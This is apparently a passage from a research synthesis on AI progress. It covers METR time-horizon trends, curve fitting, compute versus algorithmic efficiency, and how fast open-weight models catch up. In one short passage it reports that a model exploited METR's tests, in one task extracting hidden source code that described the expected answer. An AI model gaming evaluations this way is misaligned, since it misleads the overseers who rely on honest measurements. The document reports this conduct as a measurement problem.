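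Some of the apparent speed-up may come from measuring progress by task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Between 2 and 30 minutes, it hardly rises. A system that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors could reach 30 minutes with relatively little improvement. Above half an hour, the relation is close to what METR assumed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

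### Why the original tasks stopped working

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated by then. METR can't estimate a model's horizon well without enough tasks that the model fails. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

Cheating made measurement even harder. When METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more such behaviour than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Counting these runs as successes includes skill at exploiting tests in the horizon, while counting them as failures may leave out tasks the model could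 have solved honestly.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks aimed at AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR's larger update in November added tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement.

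### Could an exponential hide a ceiling?

An S-shaped, or logistic, curve begins almost exactly like an exponential. If the horizon follows

h(t) = H / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

with a ceiling of H, then early on it is nearly equal to H × e^(k(t − t₀)), an exponential with no ceiling. Dividing the first expression by the second gives exactly 1 − h/H. A logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling is therefore 10% below the matching exponential, and one at 30% is 30% below.

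Suppose the true ceiling is 40 hours, the horizon now stands at 4 hours, and the matching exponential doubles every four months:

| Months from now | Horizon with a 40-hour ceiling | Horizon with no ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 hours | 4.4 hours | 10% |
| 4 | 7.3 hours | 8.9 hours | 18% |
| 8 | 12.3 hours | 17.8 hours | 31% |
| 12 | 18.8 hours | 35.6 hours | 47% |
| 16 | 25.6 hours | 71.1 hours | 64% |
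| 24 | 35.1 hours | 284 hours | 88% |

The measurements are much less precise than the first rows require. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The lower end is 47% below the estimate, so a single model measured this imprecisely could be consistent with both curves for about a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file had a lower value by October, about 4.9 hours. That revision of about 8% is nearly as large as the gap in the first row.

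A series of models is more informative than one, because some of the errors cancel out. But only a few models set a new record each year, and their errors are correlated because they all attempt the same tasks. By the time the two curves have clearly separated, the horizon is about halfway to the ceiling.

### The case for a sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for the 15 models that had led the field, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

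The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Under Ge and colleagues' measure, a 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds about 190 squared minutes to the total squared error, but a tenfold error on an early model's horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models. The logistic curve also has one more adjustable parameter, and neither group tested its curve on models left out of the fit.

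Later models provided that test, and they exceeded the ceiling this particular curve implies. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If this one reached that point in June 2025 and passed close to GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Within a year, Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more. METR's change of tasks in January can't account for a gap that large.

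Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and did not offer the curve as a forecast. They argue that a succession of separate technologies can look like one exponential. They model the horizon roughly as a base model's ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, as the disappointing reports about pretraining appeared, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

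If three components each double every year, their product grows eightfold a year. When one levels off, the product still grows fourfold, then twofold after the second stops, and not at all after the third. Growth continues at the old rate only if someone adds a new component in time. On this account, METR's trend is real, but extrapolating it assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming, which the data don't guarantee.

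This version has held up better than the single curve, partly because it is harder to test. Its forecast and METR's were almost the same until July 2026, by which time METR's original tasks could no longer measure the best models. The exponential gains in METR's November update count against a plateau, but they come from a different set of tasks. And if progress continues, a supporter can always attribute it to another component.

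The history of ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-4.5 fits the idea of successive S-curves, with gains from reasoning taking over as gains from pretraining slowed. But pretraining compute remained useful. GPT-4.5 stored more knowledge than its predecessor, and in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger base model raised the ceiling of reinforcement learning. So a component may still improve the next one after its own gains have slowed.

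### Where models still lag

If AI progress is nearing a ceiling anywhere, it is most likely in work that a program can't score. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning depends on checking answers, so it helps less when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

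Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that writing the code wasn't the difficulty.

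According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the best systems scored below 20% at reproducing whole astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a test of research questions, the best system scored 38.8% and experts with PhDs scored 83.5%. These scores show a lag, but a single score on each test can't show that the lag is permanent. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best model scored below 1% six months before Astra scored 62.7%.

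OpenAI's figures on its own research are more useful because they follow real work over time. Its agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's November report.

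Naam reads OpenAI's data far less favourably. He finds that the agents can handle tasks of only about 16 minutes with 80% reliability, even after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and broken tools. For Google's models the figure is about 9 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

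The two readings are compatible. Drawing a METR-style curve through OpenAI's two success rates, with each set of tasks placed near the middle of its range, gives roughly this:

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. The second row is a long extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more, so it may be close to Naam's adjusted figure only by luck. Still, it is believable that agents got much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones.

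A flat 80% horizon could have causes other than a limit on the models. If a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, no improvement on long tasks will raise the horizon. Success rates at OpenAI ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If those tasks are harder, progress will look slower than it is.

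In September, Naam (2026) doubted in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI would suddenly run away, but he didn't predict a ceiling either. He expected AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology. At OpenAI, most of the staff surveyed still credited people with the key ideas behind the company's latest models. One pretraining researcher agreed that people were better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

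## How much of the advance is owed to compute, and what if compute stops growing?

People may still supply most of the key ideas in AI research, but developers use a lot of compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI found in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. On that basis, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training takes only about a tenth of a developer's research compute.

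Compute has grown while methods have improved, so researchers can't easily tell how much each has contributed to better models. Their estimates imply that compute accounts for anywhere from about a third to nearly nine tenths of the advance. If compute stopped growing, better methods would probably still bring some progress, but it might be much slower because some of the most important methods save little compute until a developer uses a lot of it.

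### Effective compute

Researchers put the two contributions on one scale with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in efficiency

A new method that matches the old one's results with a third of the compute is three times as efficient, so a developer who adopts it in effect triples their compute. "Methods" here includes training data as well as networks and training procedures.

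According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of this growth are calculated from their logarithms, so compute's share in this example is log 5 / log 15, or 59%.

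The calculation is easy once the gain from methods is known, but estimates of that gain differ enormously.

### How fast do methods improve?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They collected hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its date. They credited better methods with whatever improvement the formula linked to the date alone. That improvement came to roughly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

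Ho has since become much less confident in this result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives the estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. He also concedes that the formula treated all developers' methods as equally good at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could seriously bias the result, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

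In December 2025, Ho and colleagues tried a different approach, using the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. They took three families of Llama models. Within a family, the models shared a recipe and differed mainly in compute, so the differences in capability showed what compute alone could do. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 units.
2. They subtracted this effect from the progress of leading models. The remaining improvement was about 0.30 units a year, which is as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have added.

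Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so methods accounted for slightly over half. But the yearly gain in efficiency could be anywhere from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step. Compute did less for the Llama 3.1 models than for the two older families, and when compute appears to do less, more of the progress is attributed to methods. Using only the Llama 3.1 models would give an estimate of 20-fold a year, compared with fourfold using only the Llama 2 models.

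Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then measured how quickly the minimum compute used to reach that level fell.

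The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that Scher weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, since some of the lines were fitted to only a handful of models. A commenter suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed the same.

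Trends drawn through so few models can be badly wrong. As Ho points out, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or over 200 million, in a year.

The main estimates imply very different shares for compute, assuming that compute itself grows fivefold a year:

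| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 47% |
| Ho's later best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 41% |
| Scher's best guess, for catching up | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 35% |

In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that gains from algorithmic progress were about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately cautious figure of tenfold a year for growth in effective compute. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, that would leave only a factor of two for methods.

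OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. From this and similar comparisons of GPT models, which avoid most of the statistics, Ho calculates a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency a year. Methods have clearly improved a great deal, although this is only one benchmark and a small recent model may owe part of its score to larger models that helped to train it.

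### Reaching an old level or a new one

Scher's estimate is for catching up, which means using less compute to reach a level that some model has already reached. Pushing the frontier forward is a different task and may well be slower.

Distillation can make AI progress look less dependent on compute than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could copy it. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of ability, but it doesn't provide a way to reach a higher one.

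Developers who are catching up also know that the result is possible, and they may know something about how the leader achieved it. Scher lists both advantages and says that his figures don't measure progress at the frontier.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer.

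Methods mattered much more at lower levels of performance. The compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

The frontier figure depends heavily on the choice of models. The compute of the top models in the data grew almost 5,000-fold, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have produced only about a 50-fold increase over the same period. The top model for the first period was Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available and had used far more compute. The last top model was GPT-4.5, which probably used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

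Starting from GPT-4 would change the estimate of compute's share of the advance. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period. Compared with a tenfold increase in actual compute, that puts compute's share at about 53%. The data also end before GPT-5, which was stronger than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute.

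The same study found that efficiency varies widely between developers and between models, which is a reason to distrust any single rate of progress for methods. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute and DeepSeek about 2.3 times. Even after adjusting for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these differences probably come from uncounted compute, such as that used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's Phi models.

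### Methods that need scale

If training efficiency had improved tenfold every year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two networks are fairly similar in design.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period, such as better optimisers and activation functions. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for things they had not tested, such as better data, the total reduction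 for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

They attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that save more as compute grows. One was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, with Transformers. In their experiments, Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The other was following Chinchilla's advice instead of Kaplan's on how to balance model size and the amount of training text.

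A saving grows in this way when the new method has a steeper scaling curve. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−a with the old method and as C^−b with the new one, where b is larger. The compute saved by switching is then proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b is 0.7, the saving doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. A method that saves a factor of 10 at 10¹⁸ operations would save a factor of 320 at 10²³, even if nobody had improved it. Someone measuring efficiency against the old method would report steady progress in methods, although only the amount of compute had changed.

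Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Compute saved by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the total, and better data may explain part of the difference.

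If this is right, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, because Transformers and the added compute would each have contributed much less without the other. The answer also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

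These large savings are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations. The largest network had only 29 million parameters. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slope 25% larger or smaller, the two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

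A more recent experiment suggests that better data contributed more than better model recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Together they multiplied efficiency by about 1.57 a year, roughly half the rate in the 2024 estimate.

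Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it stopped large training runs from failing, which made it possible for developers to use more compute. A small experiment can't detect that benefit. It also can't show whether careful data selection matters as much for large models, which can absorb more text of mixed quality.

### If compute grows more slowly

Suppose ability rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, ability rises by 0.70 of that amount each year, since the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, ability rises by 0.18 of that amount, about a quarter as much. If compute stops growing, ability rises only if methods improve.

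The outcome therefore depends heavily on what happens to methods. The estimates by Ho and colleagues allow a rough calculation of two cases. In one, methods keep adding 0.30 units a year regardless of compute. In the other, progress in methods slows in proportion to compute, because researchers have less compute for experiments and methods that need scale yield smaller gains. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 units.

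| Yearly growth in compute | Added directly by compute | Total if methods keep their pace | Total if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 2 times | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| No growth | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

With no growth in compute, progress would continue at about half its present pace in the first case and stop in the second.

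Some recent history supports the first case. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute did not grow much, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale. But developers were spending more compute on experiments, reinforcement learning and inference during these years, so this history does not show what would happen if all compute stopped growing.

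### A forecast for time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues worked out the second case for METR's time horizons. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times more compute multiplied the horizon by roughly 2.8.
2. Methods improve through experiments, and the only input that limits this research is compute. Over time, the growth rate of efficiency becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
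3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's compute. Both parts of effective compute then slow down together, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. On those plans, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The comparison is with a simple continuation of the time-horizon trend:

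| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen in the slow period. The delays also grow if returns to compute diminish, and there are hints of this in the data from the two model families. With a curve that allows for diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

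The forecast's dates already look too late. It assumes that horizons had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours would have grown to about five hours by the following spring, when Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The rule linking horizons to compute could still hold, but only if compute grew faster than expected or some other input became more important.

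The second step is the most debatable, though it has some historical support. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and concluded that the biggest ones had required large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Researchers at leading companies also report that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving compute growth still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%.

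### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues rules out from the start the possibility that AI systems take over so much of the research that progress speeds up without more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, examines this possibility. Tadepalli holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed, and finds that two things must happen quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating.

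AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do will slow research down. They must also become more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research. If they take on more tasks without becoming more efficient, developers have to divide a fixed amount of compute among more tasks, leaving less for each.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research. A return above 1 on efficiency means that doubling cumulative research more than doubles the amount of automated research the same chips can supply, so each gain in efficiency supplies enough research to produce the next. The central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so this condition may or may not hold. The condition on the share of tasks looks more likely to hold, with a return of 3.45.

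Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers have found hard to estimate. In the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, progress kept accelerating 85% of the time, compared with never in the slowest fifth.

These simulations don't refute the compute-slowdown forecast, because each model leaves out something the other includes. Tadepalli counts the compute that runs automated researchers, but not possible shortages of compute for experiments or training. Whitfill and colleagues count experiments and training, but their main model leaves out both human and AI researchers. Ho thinks compute shortages will probably prevent runaway progress, though he doesn't rule it out. Better training data or reinforcement learning tasks might help get around these shortages, since AI researchers could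 perhaps produce them without much larger training runs.

### Money, chips and memory to 2030

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times as much as today, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If chip efficiency keeps doubling every two years, it will improve almost sixfold in five years. Developers would have to supply the remaining factor of about 530 by buying more chips or running them for longer. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run today would then have to spend over $500 billion on one in 2030.

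The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of that growth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which includes this figure, also estimates that each year the world's chips can do about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as the year before and move about 4.1 times as much data to and from memory.

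Supply is therefore growing quickly, but more slowly than the largest training runs have been. If those runs kept growing fivefold a year while total capacity grew 3.4-fold, their share of capacity would rise almost sevenfold in five years. Developers could sustain that for a while by taking chips from other uses, but not indefinitely.

One of those other uses is serving customers. Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. It also estimated how much the roughly 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, could supply. Running a trillion-parameter model, these chips could generate about 20 billion output tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only about 500 million if each request had 128,000 tokens of input, as in some long agent tasks.

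Memory is a large part of the problem. To write each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the earlier text from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle until the data arrives. When a chip serves many users at once, they share each fetch of the parameters, but each user has a separate record of earlier text, which grows with the length of the task.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of compute is probably near if these trends continue, especially for long agent tasks. It expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough that these users may not end up with worse models than they have now. The demand figures are very rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that generate today's tokens are. A shortage would leave developers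 fewer chips for training and experiments, but higher prices could help pay for new chips.

Several forecasters expect the growth of training compute to slow before 2030. In a 2025 analysis cited by Whitfill and colleagues, Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to longer lead times between deciding to expand and having the new capacity. Ord expects money to be the limit, at least for reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues add energy constraints, chip supply and regulation as possible causes, and warn that any of these could also slow improvements in methods. Mertens and colleagues expect that the frontier could advance significantly more slowly if compute stops growing at its past rate, even if smaller models keep becoming more capable for a given amount of compute.

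## Once an ability is reached, does it last, and does the lead?

Smaller models can keep improving while the frontier slows, because they are mostly catching up with abilities that more expensive models already have. Catching up has recently taken about three months to a year, and anyone can download many of the models that do it.

Once an ability has spread like that, it is very hard to lose. But the leader's advantage at any given level of ability has lasted only months, though the best closed models have stayed ahead by moving on to the next level. In theory, even a developer whose compute grows much faster than everyone else's would eventually lose its lead on some measures but extend it forever on others.

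### How soon others catch up

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It found an average lag of four months for the first months of 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months on hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes two later results.

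| Test | Date of result | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks | Mid-2026 | just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
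| Epoch's index of cyber abilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. AISI's own measurements suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed from the six to ten months it had found through most of 2025.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. The average four-month lag on Epoch's index corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on AISI's short tasks. But CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Both findings can be right, because two closed models released in April showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that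 AISI had ever measured.

Catching up also takes less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on the index in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with roughly eleven times the compute, though the estimate for GPT-5's compute is speculative.

Some of these models run on home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

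### How abilities spread

The simplest way to catch up is to copy a method. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes an earlier case, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. This fits Wiener's remark that knowing a problem has an answer is half the work.

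Developers with less compute also invent new methods. DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, was the best open pretrained model of its time and used a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3, the next best, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Others improve small models by training them for longer. By mid-2025, recent open-weight models were trained on about 20 times as much text per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio from the Chinchilla results. This is an inefficient way to reach a low loss, but the resulting model takes little compute to run.

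Distillation copies the ability more directly. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and keeps the answers, preferably after checking them. The developer then trains a smaller model to predict those answers token by token. In the strict form of distillation, the smaller model also learns the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. A rival who can only buy a closed model's answers usually doesn't get those probabilities.

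Distillation doesn't need much text. About four billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while Chinchilla's pretraining used 1.4 trillion. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

Smaller models keep less of the teacher's ability, as Epoch AI shows with versions of Qwen2.5 that learned from R1:

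| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model does impressively well on MATH but poorly on everything else. Its GPQA score is only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. Judging by MATH alone, a reader would badly overestimate how much of R1's ability fits into 1.5 billion parameters.

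Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so a saving of that size would not close the gap on its own. Ho also points out that copying methods gives poorer companies little advantage, since richer ones can read DeepSeek's papers too. He therefore doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can fully compete at the frontier.

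That looked a bit too pessimistic three months later, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked second on one index of overall ability and third on another. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, attributes K3's performance to ordinary scaling of data, methods and training tasks, and gives little or no credit to unauthorised distillation from US models. This is an outsider's judgement, since only Moonshot knows what it trained K3 on.

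### Does matching the score mean matching the ability?

A model that matches a leading model on benchmarks is often less useful in practice, at least at first. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it had matched o1 on several benchmarks. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are roughly right, useful ability took about a year and a half longer to spread than benchmark scores did.

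The gap can also depend on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks, but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts.

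General benchmarks are a poor guide to particular abilities. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 rivalled the leading US models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later, and cites this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3's scores on general tests don't contradict Amodei's claim about hacking. Epoch AI later estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is at the low end of Amodei's range.

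There is also evidence from real software, not just benchmarks, that dangerous abilities spread. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, and anyone with the hardware can run the model.

### How an ability can be lost or withheld

A new version of a model can be worse than the old one at some tasks. After reinforcement learning, for example, the Qwen model could no longer solve a programming problem it had been able to solve before. GPT-4's overall score on Epoch's index fell from 126 for the March 2023 version to 122 for the June version, though the error ranges overlap and the drop may not be real. If the developer replaces the old version, users lose whatever only that version did well.

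AI companies also retire models. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would end outside developers' access to GPT-4.5 that July, less than five months after its launch, although the model could correctly answer far more factual questions than GPT-4o.

Some models may never be released publicly. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. A developer can also release a model but withhold part of its ability, for example by training it to refuse certain requests.

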